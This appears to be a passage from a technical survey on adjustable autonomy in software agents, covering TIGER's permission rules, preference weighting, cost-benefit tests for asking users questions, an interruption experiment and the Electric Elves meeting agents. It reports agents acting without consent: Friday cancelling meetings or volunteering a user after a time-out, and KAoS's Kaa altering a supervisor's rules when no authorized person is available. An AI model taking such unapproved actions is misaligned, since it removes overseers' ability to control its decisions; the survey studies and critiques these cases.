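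Researchers also disagree about what the adjustment changes. Huber, in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, measures how well an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and plans are insulated from outside influence by counting the layers of reasoning and representation on the shortest route to each of them. An agent that believes everything it hears has little autonomy over its beliefs, and one that checks first has more. This measure can help decide how far an agent should trust incoming messages, but it doesn't count the decisions the agent must refer to somebody else.

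*Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it is allowed or obliged to do, which fits TIGER better. A truck that needs permission to abandon its survey is still able to abandon it, but is no longer allowed to do so on its own. In other systems, an agent such as the delivery robot at the fire door asks because it lacks an ability or a fact, and changing the rules would not remove its need to ask.

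### When rules conflict

Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, claim that rules about autonomy cannot conflict with one another. They don't explain why, but the reason is probably that these rules can only require the agent to ask, never forbid it from asking. If two rules require permission for the same action, the agent can satisfy both by asking. The claim would fail if the supervisor could also write a rule such as "do not disturb me before eight", which could forbid a question that another rule requires. KAoS, the rule system that Bradshaw and colleagues describe, needs a way to settle conflicts because its rules can permit or forbid actions and impose or waive duties.

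Conflicts do arise in the other kind of guidance that TIGER accepts, strategy preferences, which recommend how an agent should do its work. One of Myers and Morley's examples is to adopt any medical emergency that involves more than five people. At first, they treated each preference as a filter that removed every plan it disapproved of. Two opposite preferences would then remove all the plans. So they gave each preference *q* a weight, GPriority(*q*), and had the agent rank each plan *p* by

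GRanking(*p*) = Σ GPriority(*q*⁺) − Σ GPriority(*q*⁻),

where *q*⁺ stands for the preferences that the plan satisfies and *q*⁻ for those it violates.

Suppose the preference for medical emergencies has a weight of 5 and a preference against interrupting surveys has a weight of 3. Leaving for the emergency scores 5 − 3 = 2, and staying scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the truck leaves. If the supervisor now adds a preference of weight 3 for keeping trucks near the coast, and the casualties are inland, leaving scores 5 − 6 = −1 and staying scores 6 − 5 = 1. The truck stays, although nobody decided that two minor preferences should outweigh an emergency. A supervisor who wants emergencies always to come first has to give that preference more weight than all the preferences that could conflict with it combined.

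A preference can also conflict with what the agent is already doing. Suppose every vehicle is busy when an emergency with eight casualties occurs. The supervisor clearly wants a vehicle to go, but only a free vehicle can use the plan for responding immediately. In Myers and Morley's account, the only usable plan left is to ignore the emergency, which the preference forbids. Their printed plans don't quite match this account, because they also let a busy agent queue the new task. That would satisfy the preference as written, although the casualties would still have to wait until the survey was over.

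To resolve this, the agent builds a new plan that first frees the vehicle and then responds to the emergency. It can free the vehicle by pausing or ending the vehicle's current task, and it must clean up in either case. For example, a truck that has already loaded supplies might have to leave them at a local depot for another vehicle to deliver. Morley and his later co-authors addressed this problem with CALO's suspend and abort methods. In TIGER, the researchers wrote the clean-up by hand, which was feasible because each task had fewer than five subtasks and the tasks did not affect one another.

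TIGER considers such a plan only under three conditions:

- The current task is not nearly finished, judging by the expected time remaining.
- The new task has at least as high a priority as the current one.
- At least one of the supervisor's preferences applies and recommends the plan.

If they hold, the truck may pause its survey without asking anyone. A permission requirement could still make it ask, but only if the new plan had the label named in the requirement.

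Myers and Morley considered other ways to decide when a new task justifies interrupting an old one. A single formula could weigh every factor, but it would have to compare things that have no common measure, such as an unfinished survey and a delayed rescue. Referring every conflict to the supervisor might burden her with constant decisions. They preferred to have her write policies for the clear cases and have the agent ask her about the rest. One such policy would let an agent change its current work only for a higher-priority task, and only if the clean-up required stayed below a set limit. They intended to replace TIGER's three fixed conditions with such policies.

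### What the prototype tested

TIGER covers only part of the framework. In the 2001 version, the agents handled permission requirements but not consultation requirements, and the permission requirements applied only to how a vehicle's agent managed its tasks, such as adopting, postponing, transferring or abandoning them. The supervisor could also choose how often the agents sent her notifications and how detailed these were.

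TIGER is better evidence that such rules can work inside a BDI agent's loop than that they are useful, although Myers and Morley say it "already demonstrates the value" of directability for managing complex groups of agents. Neither paper reports an experiment, with or without human supervisors, or gives data on how many questions the trucks asked, how long the answers took, or how the results compared with those of trucks that never asked. The project also excluded the design of the supervisor's display, although her answers may depend heavily on how it presents the questions.

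### Reasons to use rules

A permission requirement is useful mainly because people can predict its effects. A supervisor who requires trucks to ask before abandoning an important survey can plan on the assumption that they will. Bradshaw and colleagues list predictability as one of three requirements for working together, along with shared knowledge and the ability to redirect one another. A colleague who takes over the night shift can read the rules to learn which questions to expect, and if a truck asks something odd, she can find the rule that made it ask. An agent that weighed probabilities might ask at better moments, but she would find it harder to work out why it had asked.

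The supervisor doesn't have to estimate any probabilities either, and in the days after a hurricane she would have little to base them on. She does have to choose the 3 in "Priority > 3", but she can make that rough judgement about downsides from experience.

Rules can also reflect how much a supervisor trusts a particular agent. She might require a newly installed helicopter agent to ask before it abandons any task, then relax the rule after a week without mistakes. *Human Directability of Agents* (Myers and Morley, 2001) stresses that the supervisor's policies influence agents while the agents are running, so she would not need a programmer to change the rule.

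The rules' reliability depends partly on where they are checked. TIGER's check is part of the agent and relies on the labels, so if a programmer forgets to label a plan "Abandon", the truck can use it to abandon a survey without asking. KAoS enforces its rules from outside the agent so that a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself. Bradshaw and colleagues also suggest using such rules to impose joint intentions theory's duty to notify. They had begun to collect examples for testing in studies of real work but report no results.

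### Reasons to doubt them

A rule covers only the situations its author foresaw. Suppose a truck is surveying a village at priority 2 and sees that the only dam above the village has begun to crack. If the truck abandons the survey for a routine errand of priority 3, it doesn't need permission, so it leaves without telling the supervisor anything. The truck's programmer may not have written a plan for reporting cracked dams either. Assuming that the agents' plans cover all their work is convenient in a simulation, but unforeseen events are common after a real hurricane.

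The same rule also makes agents ask when nothing is at stake. If a helicopter photographed a bridge ten minutes ago, a truck on its way to survey that bridge at priority 4 still has to ask before abandoning the survey. Each question may be short, but together they change the supervisor's job. Bradshaw and colleagues compare automated help to having a five-year-old help with the dishes, where you watch the child instead of washing.

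Suppose the agents consider abandoning a survey 60 times an hour and the surveys' priorities are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The rule covers priorities 4 to 10, so the supervisor gets about 38 questions an hour. Raising the threshold from 3 to 7 reduces that to about 16. But the new rule removes questions by priority alone, and some of the 22 it removes may have been the ones she most needed to see.

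Myers and Morley can reply that the supervisor is free to revise her rules whenever they work badly. This is an advantage over the fixed authority levels of earlier systems. Revision probably works well against needless questions, because she notices every one, but less well against missing ones. When a truck should have asked but didn't, she may not find out until the damage appears, and perhaps not even then. A busy supervisor who revises her rules from experience will therefore tend to loosen them. She could correct for this by having the trucks report each survey they abandon without permission and reading a sample of the reports at the end of the day.

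Letting agents ask when no rule requires it would also help. Myers and Morley list as future work an agent that starts a discussion with the supervisor when following her guidance would interfere with its goals. Such an agent could question a rule that kept it from the casualties, but it would still need a way to recognise that it should ask her about the cracked dam.

Bradshaw and colleagues added a component named Kaa to KAoS that can change the supervisor's rules when they have led to poor performance, or seem likely to, and no competent person with the authority to change them is available. Kaa compares the expected utility of several changes, such as granting an agent a new permission, with that of leaving the rules as they are. For example, it might let a truck abandon surveys freely while the supervisor is asleep. But somebody has to give Kaa the probabilities and values for this comparison,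 and the supervisor's rules had made those unnecessary.

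## Deciding whether a question is worth the interruption

An agent that has probabilities and values can use them to decide, case by case, whether to ask a person for help. Fleming and Cohen (2001) gave designers a procedure for this in *A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative AI Systems*, and returned to it in 2004. Their subject was mixed-initiative systems, not BDI agents. In a mixed-initiative system, a program and its user work on a problem together, and either can take the lead.

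*Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users* (Jung, 2010) describes a system that estimates how much better it would do at its task if it asked the user a question. It then estimates the cost of asking, and asks only if the benefit is greater.

### The benefit of an answer

Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel for an engineer who leaves at noon. She is either in Room 210 or in the basement workshop, and the robot has time to try only one. The caretaker may know where she is. The robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that she is in Room 210. If she is there and the robot goes there, it will certainly reach her in time. If she is in the workshop and the robot goes there, its chance of reaching her in time is five in six, because the lift is slow. A successful delivery is worth 100 points. These numbers are invented.

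The robot first works out how well it can do alone. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*res*) × U(*res*),

where the sum covers every possible result *res* of the action, P is the result's probability and U is its value. Going to Room 210 has an expected utility of 70, and going to the workshop has one of 0.3 × 5/6 × 100 = 25. The better action gives EU(not ask), which is 70.

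Next, the robot works out how well it would do with an answer:

EU(answer) = Σ P(*r*) × EU(*a* | *r*).

Here *r* is a possible answer, and *a* is the action the robot would choose after receiving it. Suppose the caretaker is always right. In 70 per cent of cases, the robot would go to Room 210 and always succeed. In the other 30 per cent, it would go to the workshop and succeed five times out of six. EU(answer) is therefore 70 + 25 = 95.

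But the caretaker may not reply, or may not know. In either case, the robot falls back on its own best action. If *P* is the probability of a useful answer, then

EU(ask) = *P* × EU(answer) + (1 − *P*) × EU(not ask).

The benefit of asking is EU(ask) − EU(not ask), which simplifies to *P* × (EU(answer) − EU(not ask)). If *P* is 0.8, the benefit is 0.8 × (95 − 70) = 20. The robot should ask if the penalty for asking is 10 points, but not if it is 25. If *P* is only 0.3, the benefit falls to 7.5, so the robot should not ask even if the penalty is 10.

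Fleming and Cohen relate the chance of a useful answer to whether the person has the knowledge, would understand the request and is willing to reply. If these are independent, their probabilities multiply. Three chances of 93 per cent give a *P* of about 0.8, and three of 67 per cent give about 0.3, so moderate doubts on each point can rule out a question. Willingness may also depend on what the person thinks the question is for. In Kamar, Gal and Grosz's model, an agent considers both how much an interruption would benefit the group and how the people in it perceive that benefit.

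An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. In one of Jung's examples, an agent guides a fire brigade after an earthquake. The direct route crosses a bridge that may have collapsed, and the other is longer but avoids it. Asking about the bridge is useful because the answer decides the route. If the longer route were too slow to save the building, the brigade would have to try the bridge anyway, and the agent should not spend time asking. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) similarly points out that when a system asks users about their preferences, even relevant information may barely improve the decision.

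### How earlier questions raise the cost

The two main costs Fleming and Cohen consider are the time the exchange takes and the bother to the user. The total cost is a weighted sum of the two, and the weights must convert both to the same units as the benefit.

To estimate the bother, the system looks back over its previous questions. It calculates the "bother so far" as

BSF = Σ *c*(*I*) × β^*t*(*I*),

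where *I* is an interaction with the user, including the one under consideration, *c*(*I*) is how bothersome it is, and *t*(*I*) is the time since it took place. The discount factor β is between 0 and 1, so old questions count for less. If β is 0.9 per minute, a question from five minutes ago counts for 59 per cent of its original bother, and one from half an hour ago for about 4 per cent.

The same history annoys some people more than others. The user's willingness, *w*, runs from 0 to 10, and determines two further quantities: Init = 10 − *w*, the cost of bothering the user at all, and α = 1.26 − 0.05*w*. The cost is then

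BotherCost = Init + (1 − α^BSF) / (1 − α).

The fraction can be read as a running total in which the first unit of bother adds 1 to the cost and each further unit adds α times as much as the one before. These additions shrink for a willing user, whose α is below 1, and grow for an unwilling user, whose α is above 1.

The table applies these formulas to questions with a bother value of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9 per minute. The last two rows assume that the agent has been asking at that rate for a long time.

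| How often the agent asks | Bother so far | Cost for a willing user (*w* = 8) | Cost for an unwilling user (*w* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 2 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| Every five minutes | 4.9 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Every minute | 20 | 8.8 | 123.4 |

If bother were the only drawback, the robot's question about the engineer, which has a benefit of 20, would be worth asking in every case except the last.

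For the willing user (*w* = 8), the cost of a question never exceeds about 9.1, however many the agent has already asked. A question with a benefit of 10 would therefore always pass the test, even if it were the fortieth the agent had asked the caretaker that morning. A willing person would probably become less willing after forty questions, and a designer could therefore lower *w* as the questions accumulate.

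Fleming and Cohen's constants are also not measurements. Jung explains that they produce curves of the desired shape for willing and unwilling users. Jung also describes a later version by Cheng, which has no ceiling and accounts for what the user is doing. Cheng suggests starting at 5 for an easy question and 20 for a hard one, then multiplying by 0.75 if the user is relaxed or 1.25 if busy, and by 0.5 if willing or 2 if unwilling. Before adding anything for recent interruptions, the estimated burden is about 1.9 for an easy question to a relaxed, willing person and 50 for a hard question to a busy, unwilling one.

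### Where the test fits in the BDI loop

Fleming and Cohen designed their model for single decisions. The system decides whether to interact, chooses an action, and carries it out to finish the task. A BDI agent makes many such decisions while pursuing several intentions, so a designer has to choose where in the agent's loop it should decide whether to interact.

The best time to decide whether to ask is probably after the agent has generated its options and before it commits to one. The test needs EU(not ask), which the agent can't estimate until it knows which plans are usable. If the reconsider function returned "ask" directly, it would have to do much of this planning and estimation on every turn, and would no longer be a quick check. It can instead return true, as in Schut and Wooldridge's loop, and leave the choice between acting and asking to the deliberation that follows.

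When the robot learns that the engineer may be in the workshop, `reconsider` returns true. The robot finds a usable plan for each of the two destinations and compares the better one with asking the caretaker. If asking is worthwhile, it adopts an intention to send the question, suspends the delivery and carries on with the post. When the caretaker's answer arrives as a new percept, the robot updates its beliefs and chooses a destination. If it has heard nothing by the time it must set off, it goes to Room 210.

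The agent also needs candidate questions to test. In Ferguson and Allen (2006), *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving*, an office assistant built on the BDI model has a record of what it needs to know to perform each task. The assistant uses this record to look for missing information, and each item in it could supply a question for Fleming and Cohen's test.

Ferguson and Allen also describe a case where a question would be sensible even though the assistant has everything it needs to act. A user asks it at 9 a.m. to buy a projector, then asks again at 5 p.m. People rarely buy projectors, so she may have forgotten the first request. A short question would be far less trouble than an unwanted projector. Ferguson and Allen suggest that a more sophisticated version of their assistant could double-check with her.

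One answer can serve several intentions. If the engineer's location would also help the robot collect a form from her, the robot should add the two benefits together, because it would interrupt the caretaker only once. The robot may also miss useful questions if it evaluates them one at a time. Suppose it needs both a door code and the location of a key to enter a storeroom. Either answer is useless without the other, so the robot would reject both questions, although asking them together might be well worth the interruption.

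The robot may also do better to ask later. Horvitz (1999) argued that systems working with users should consider uncertainty about the user's goals and focus of attention. *IWML Lecture 2* (2021) includes in its summary of Horvitz's principles weighing the benefit of deferring an action until it will be less distracting. If the caretaker is up a ladder and will be down in two minutes, the robot should compare asking now, asking in two minutes and not asking at all. Fleming and Cohen's inequality does not make this comparison, and its time cost covers the exchange but omits any loss that grows until someone replies.

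### What interruptions cost in an experiment

The burden of an interruption, one side of the inequality, can be measured. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) tested how much a robot's questions disturb the person it is helping. They recruited 30 people aged 18 to 22, mostly students of science and technical subjects. In each trial, a participant had 30 seconds to memorise ten related words, such as cities or fruits, then walked across an area eight metres square to one of four stations and wrote down the words they remembered. Each station required a different colour of pen, which the robot had to fetch, so it asked the participant where they were going.

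An operator controlled the robot out of sight, and participants believed that it was acting by itself. Each participant first completed a control trial with no question and then 15 trials with one, in random order, for a total of 450 trials with questions. The researchers varied three things:

- the distance between robot and participant (1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres)
- the timing (at the start of the walk or partway through)
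- the wording (whether she was going to a particular station, whether her station's sign included a particular shape, or which station she was going to).

The questions had almost no effect on memory. Participants recalled 75.3 per cent of the words without a question and between 74.9 and 75.8 per cent with one, depending on the condition. Only one of the 27 comparisons with the control was statistically significant. When the robot asked from five metres away, slightly more of the words participants wrote down were wrong. With that many comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

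Participants' opinions of the robot changed more. They rated it significantly less helpful in every condition with a question, and more distracting when it asked from five metres away or asked the open question about which station they were going to. The timing did not significantly affect how distracting they found it. The differences were often less than one point on a five-point scale. Mannem and colleagues suggest this may be because each exchange lasted only about five seconds.

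The memory result is fairly convincing for brief questions to young, able people, although the researchers note that a task that was too easy or too hard could have hidden an effect. The control trial always came first, so greater alertness at the start or practice later could also have affected the comparison. The reported values for accuracy, one of the three memory measures, are about 0.52, but the other two measures and the paper's definitions imply about 0.74.

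The helpfulness ratings are harder to interpret. They average two questionnaire items, one of which asks whether the information the participant gave her teammate was effective, but in the control trial she had given it none. The robot also always brought the right pen, whether or not she answered correctly, so a participant who noticed this had good reason to think its questions were pointless. A robot that visibly needed the answers might have annoyed people less.

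Based on these results, a designer who considered only performance would set the interruption cost close to zero, and the agent would ask whenever an answer might help even slightly. Mannem and colleagues conclude that designers should measure the perceived cost separately. They also suggest that a robot should sometimes ask while it is close by, even if the question may prove unnecessary, because it might otherwise have to ask from further away.

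The experiment partly supports Fleming and Cohen's assumption that more demanding questions are more disruptive, since participants found the open question the most distracting. The experiment does not test their assumption about recent interruptions. Each participant answered 15 questions, but the analysis groups the trials by distance, timing and wording, not by order.

### An agent that is wrong about itself

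Measuring the drawbacks of an interruption more accurately would not improve the estimate of its benefit, which depends on the agent's own probabilities. Few agents have reliable probabilities for their plans. Overconfidence is especially harmful because the same mistaken belief that leads an agent to choose the wrong action also makes asking seem unnecessary. Suppose the delivery robot is 90 per cent sure that the engineer is in Room 210, when the evidence justifies only 70 per cent. It would value asking the caretaker at 6.7 points, when the true benefit is 20. If the penalty for interrupting is 10 points, the robot would drive off without asking, even though it should have asked.

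An underconfident agent instead asks too often, but its user is likely to notice needless questions sooner than missing ones, as TIGER's supervisor would. How well existing agents recognise that they need help is an empirical question.

One reply is that an agent can learn its estimates. Fleming, in *The use of increasingly specific user models*, shows how a system could estimate whether a given user can answer a given question. For a new user, the system relies on stereotypes, which are groups of similar users. In his example, a user belongs mainly to one stereotype and slightly to another, and the starting weights are 72 per cent for the first stereotype, 8 per cent for the second and 20 per cent for users in general. If these groups' chances of answering a question are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, as in his sample table, the new user's estimated chance is about 0.74. The system then counts how often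 it asks this user each kind of question and how often she answers, and gradually gives her own record more weight.

This improves *P*, but the robot's error was about its own plan. It could keep a similar record of its deliveries. If it was right on only 35 of the 50 occasions when it was 90 per cent sure, it should treat 90 per cent confidence as 70 per cent. Such a record takes time to build and is little use for rare tasks. It also works only if the agent can tell when it has failed. Archibald and colleagues' drone counted parking with a broken engine as a successful retrieval, so its record would overstate how well it retrieves objects. Where there is too little data to estimate the numbers, Fleming and Cohen's 2001 paper offers a more qualitative version of the procedure.

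A designer can instead build in a margin of safety, for instance by having the robot subtract ten percentage points from its confidence before calculating the benefit of asking. At 90 per cent confidence, it would use 80 per cent, find a benefit of 13.3 points, and ask. If the true figure was 70 per cent, asking gains 20 points, or 10 after subtracting 10 for the interruption. If 90 per cent was accurate, asking gains 6.7 points, a net loss of 3.3. The margin is worth having if the robot is overconfident in this way more than one time in four, and the designer would need some record of its past performance to know whether it is. Even with the margin, a robot that was 97 per cent confident would not ask.

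Raising the stakes in the calculation also makes an agent ask more often. Jung's model, which helps an agent decide which hospital experts to call to an emergency room, includes the criticality of the task as a factor. If the engineer's parcel were worth 1,000 points instead of 100, the robot would calculate a benefit of 67 from asking at 90 per cent confidence, and would ask despite its error. But if the robot were completely certain that she was in Room 210, it would calculate a benefit of zero no matter how much the parcel was worth.

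For serious cases, a designer can therefore add a fixed rule like the one TIGER's supervisor used. A robot delivering medicine in a hospital might have to confirm the patient's identity with a nurse before it unlocks its hatch, however confident it is. The robot then only has to recognise that it is carrying medicine, which is much easier than judging how likely it is to be mistaken about the patient. Some of its questions will be unnecessary, as with TIGER's trucks.

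## Electric Elves: handing a decision to a person who may not answer

Once an agent decides to ask a question, it still has to decide how long to wait for an answer. The one-off test of whether the benefits of asking outweigh the drawbacks allows for the chance that nobody replies, but it doesn't cover what the agent should do if that happens. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* how they encountered this problem in their own office at the University of Southern California. Their project, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group a software agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant.

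Each Friday agent rescheduled its user's meetings, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. It estimated the user's location using sources such as GPS, and could send questions to the user's screen, handheld computer or phone. The agents coordinated with one another through STEAM. Scerri and colleagues do not describe them as BDI agents, but a BDI agent with an unanswered help request would be in the same position.

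Friday's hardest and most frequent decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew this better than Friday. If Friday guessed, it might cancel a meeting that the user was already walking to. If it asked and waited, the delay would mostly burden the other attendees, who had no part in the question but might sit in the meeting room until the user replied.

### The first version and its time-out

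The first Fridays learned from their users when to ask. Whenever a decision came up, the agent recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. From these records it built a decision tree, a series of tests on the facts that ends in a recommended action. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and built a second tree from those replies. If the second tree recommended acting alone, the agent took the action the first tree recommended.

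Early tests were promising, but when the second tree recommended asking, Friday waited indefinitely. Other people arrived at meetings and wasted their time because one user had not replied. The researchers therefore added a time-out. If the user had not answered within five minutes, Friday acted on its own. They then ran the system around the clock, and it made several costly mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
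- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. It had again generalised too far, and it acted when the time-out expired.

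Only the second and fourth mistakes are clearly due to the time-out. In both, Friday was right to ask, and five minutes without a reply did not make its own judgement any more reliable. A better time limit would not have prevented the fifty postponements, because Friday was not waiting for a reply when it made them. It needed to plan ahead and compare the disruption of one long delay with the greater disruption of several short ones.

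### A planned sequence of transfers

The remedy was for Friday to plan, before asking, what it would do if nobody answered. Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy, which is a sequence of two kinds of action. One kind gives the decision to the user, another person or the agent itself. The other changes the team's arrangements to allow more time for the decision, for instance by postponing the meeting. The agent works through the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

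Each strategy is a string of letters, with H for the human, A for the agent and D for a change to the arrangements. H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself, as it did with the time-out. H alone means that the agent asks and waits indefinitely. With HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting if it hears nothing, gives the human more time to decide, and finally decides for itself. With ADH, the agent has the decision first. If it is too busy to decide in time, it postpones the meeting, and if it is still busy after that, it asks the human.

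To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each:

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(*t*) × [EQ(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t*.

P(*t*) describes how likely a decision is to arrive at each moment *t*, given who has control then. EQ(*t*) is the expected quality of that decider's decision. It averages the values of the possible decisions, weighted by their probabilities, so the risk of a serious mistake lowers it. W(*t*) is the waiting cost accumulated by time *t*. The integral adds up the net value of a decision at every moment, weighted by how likely the decision is to arrive then.

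For a strategy that asks the human and takes the decision back at time *T*, the sum has two parts:

EU = ∫₀^*T* P(*t*) × [EQ_H(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t* + P(no answer by *T*) × [EQ_A(*T*) − W(*T*)].

The first part covers cases where the human answers in time. The second covers the rest, where the agent decides at *T*. The agent's decision is assumed to be instant.

### How long to wait

As an invented example, suppose a user's decision about a meeting is worth 10 points and her agent's is worth 6. She answers at a steady rate of 0.1 a minute, so the average wait is ten minutes. Each further minute of waiting loses 0.02 points for every minute already elapsed, because people in the meeting room lose patience.

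She has roughly a one in ten chance of answering in the next minute, and her answer would be 4 points better than the agent's. Waiting another minute therefore gains about 0.4 points on average. At first, a minute's delay barely lowers the score, so the agent should wait. After 20 minutes, a further minute loses 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, which cancels the gain, so the agent should take the decision back.

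| When the agent takes the decision back | Chance that the user has answered by then | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| At once, without asking | 0% | 6.0 |
| After 5 minutes | 39% | 7.4 |
| After 10 minutes | 63% | 8.0 |
| After 20 minutes | 86% | 8.3 |
| After 30 minutes | 95% | 8.2 |
| Never | 100% | 8.0 |

A five-minute time-out does worse here than waiting indefinitely. An agent that gives up after 30 minutes instead of 20 loses very little, so the designer does not need to find the exact limit.

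The agent should wait less time for a user who answers slowly. If the user took an hour to answer on average, a minute of waiting would be worth 4/60, or about 0.07, and the agent should take the decision back after little more than three minutes. This mattered in the office, where Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their screen and an hour to answer one on a handheld computer.

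The limit also depends on the waiting cost rising at an increasing rate. Scerri and colleagues show that if the cost grows by the same amount every minute and the user's rate of answering stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back. A time limit therefore makes sense only when something changes during the wait. In the example, if each minute cost 0.2, waiting another minute would always be worth it, while at 0.5 the agent should not ask in the first place.

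If the user answers at a steady rate, she is as likely to reply in the twentieth minute of silence as in the first. Scerri and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation for people who are moving about. But a user who has been silent for twenty minutes may have left her phone in a drawer. Suppose there is a one in five chance that she never sees the question, and that she otherwise answers at the same rate as before. Each silent minute then makes it more likely that no answer is coming, and the agent should take the decision back after about 11 minutes instead of 20.

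### Buying time

At the 20-minute mark, the agent could postpone the meeting instead of deciding. If it postpones at time Δ by *D* minutes, at a one-off cost *C*, a decision at a later time *t* is worth

EQ(*t*) − W(Δ) − [W(*t* − *D*) − W(Δ − *D*)] − *C*.

Postponing by *D* minutes doesn't remove the cost already incurred, but it resets the cost of each further minute to what it was *D* minutes earlier. In the example, a 15-minute postponement returns the cost per minute to its five-minute level of 0.1. The agent can then wait another 15 minutes before that cost is back at 0.4, and the user has a 78 per cent chance of answering in that time. The extra wait is worth about 1.4 points, so the agent should postpone if the disruption costs everyone else less than that.

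After those 15 minutes, the agent faces the same choice again. If the penalty for postponing were always 1 point, it would keep postponing until the user answered, which is close to what the Friday with the fifty postponements did. Each delay of a meeting annoys people more than the last, so the designer has to make the penalty grow with each one. Scerri and colleagues prove that for any number of postponements, some combination of penalties, response times and decision qualities makes that number the best choice, so no single number is right everywhere.

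In their model, postponing is most useful when the user is moderately likely to answer. A user who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time, and one who hardly ever answers won't use it.

### Computing the strategy

A string such as HDHA fixes the order of events in advance, but Friday's situation changed while it waited. For example, a user who saw questions within minutes in her office might leave and be reachable only by phone. Friday therefore used a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards.

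For a meeting, the state included who had control of the decision, whether the user had replied, the time relative to the meeting, where the user was and what had happened to the meeting so far. With time divided finely, this came to 2,800 states. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. It gained reward if the meeting took place and more if the user was there. It lost reward for keeping people waiting, for each rescheduling and for contacting the user, and it lost more for a phone message than for a box on the screen. A fourth rescheduling had an infinite penalty, which ruled it out.

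A standard method called value iteration finds the best action in each state. The program first sets each state's value to its immediate reward. For each state, it then finds the action with the highest total of immediate reward and average value of the states that may follow, and makes that total the state's new value. It repeats this step so that the values of earlier states reflect the consequences of later events. The result is a policy, which specifies one action for every state.

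*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of such a policy. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user is still absent when the meeting is due to start, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again. Because the policy covers every state in the model, Friday does not have to commit to a time limit when it asks. It looks up the best action again whenever the user moves or the clock advances.

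### Seven months in the office

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. It monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and for most users Friday made at least half of the delays on its own. The agents also auctioned seven slots for research presentations. They chose the presenter for five, and people stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

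Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the earlier mistakes after the MDP replaced the decision trees. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes sooner than necessary. Members of the group almost stopped emailing one another about delays. This is encouraging, since few research agents have run for so long among people with real meetings to attend. But the designers were among the users, and they had no comparison group. They also don't report how many decisions the first version made, so readers can't compare the two versions' error rates. A ban on fourth postponements and a large penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting might have prevented some of the earlier mistakes even without a planned strategy.

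The users adapted too, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided that they were late and moved the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page. In *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall that they designed the project to study coordination among agents and did not expect the problems that emerged with privacy, social norms and the agents' level of autonomy.

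Calculations with the model support the general approach. For a small meeting with the user in her office, the expected utility was 14.8 if Friday decided alone, 41.9 if it asked and later took the decision back, and −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely. For a large meeting in which an absent user would play only a passive part, asking and taking the decision back scored 14.6, no better than deciding alone, and adding a postponement reduced the score to 7.7. The lowest score for waiting indefinitely was −2 × 10¹⁷. This figure results from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, and it greatly overstates the harm of a late reply to a meeting request.

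The MDP's policies largely agreed with the best strategies in these calculations, although four of the six policies began with two postponements that the simpler model did not include. Scerri and colleagues also generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible deciders. In 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy handed over control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, the agent did best to give the decision to the most competent decider and leave it there. If waiting did a lot of harm, the best strategy was to give that decider a short time to respond before the agent acted itself.

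A planned sequence of this kind does not always need an MDP. The situation varied little from one presentation auction to the next, so the researchers tried replacing the MDP with three lines of code that let the human team leader choose and took the decision back at a suitable time. In three real auctions, the MDP closed the bidding with 25, 14 and 29 per cent of the time remaining, and the short program would have closed it with 26, 20 and 23 per cent remaining. A designer whose agent always asks the same person the same kind of question can probably calculate one good time limit and reuse it.

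As the MDP's penalty for rescheduling was raised, the number of states in which Friday would ask first increased, then fell. Friday could decide alone when a mistaken delay did little harm, and it could confidently decide against a delay when the penalty was extremely high.

The same rise and fall appeared when the researchers increased the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but for a more worrying reason. When the penalty was high, Friday acted alone to avoid the risk of a slow reply, even though its own decisions were poor. An agent built this way consults people least when they are under the most time pressure, which may also be when a mistake does the most harm.

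### What a strategy adds to a pause

A transfer-of-control strategy would give the platoon that halted for enemy movement a time limit and a fallback, such as withdrawing to its last waypoint if it heard nothing within three minutes. For a BDI agent, the strategy could be a short plan that starts when the agent suspends an intention so that it can ask for help. The plan sends the question, sets a timer and specifies what to do when it runs out. If the agent then takes the decision back, the plan should withdraw the question and check the intention's resume conditions.

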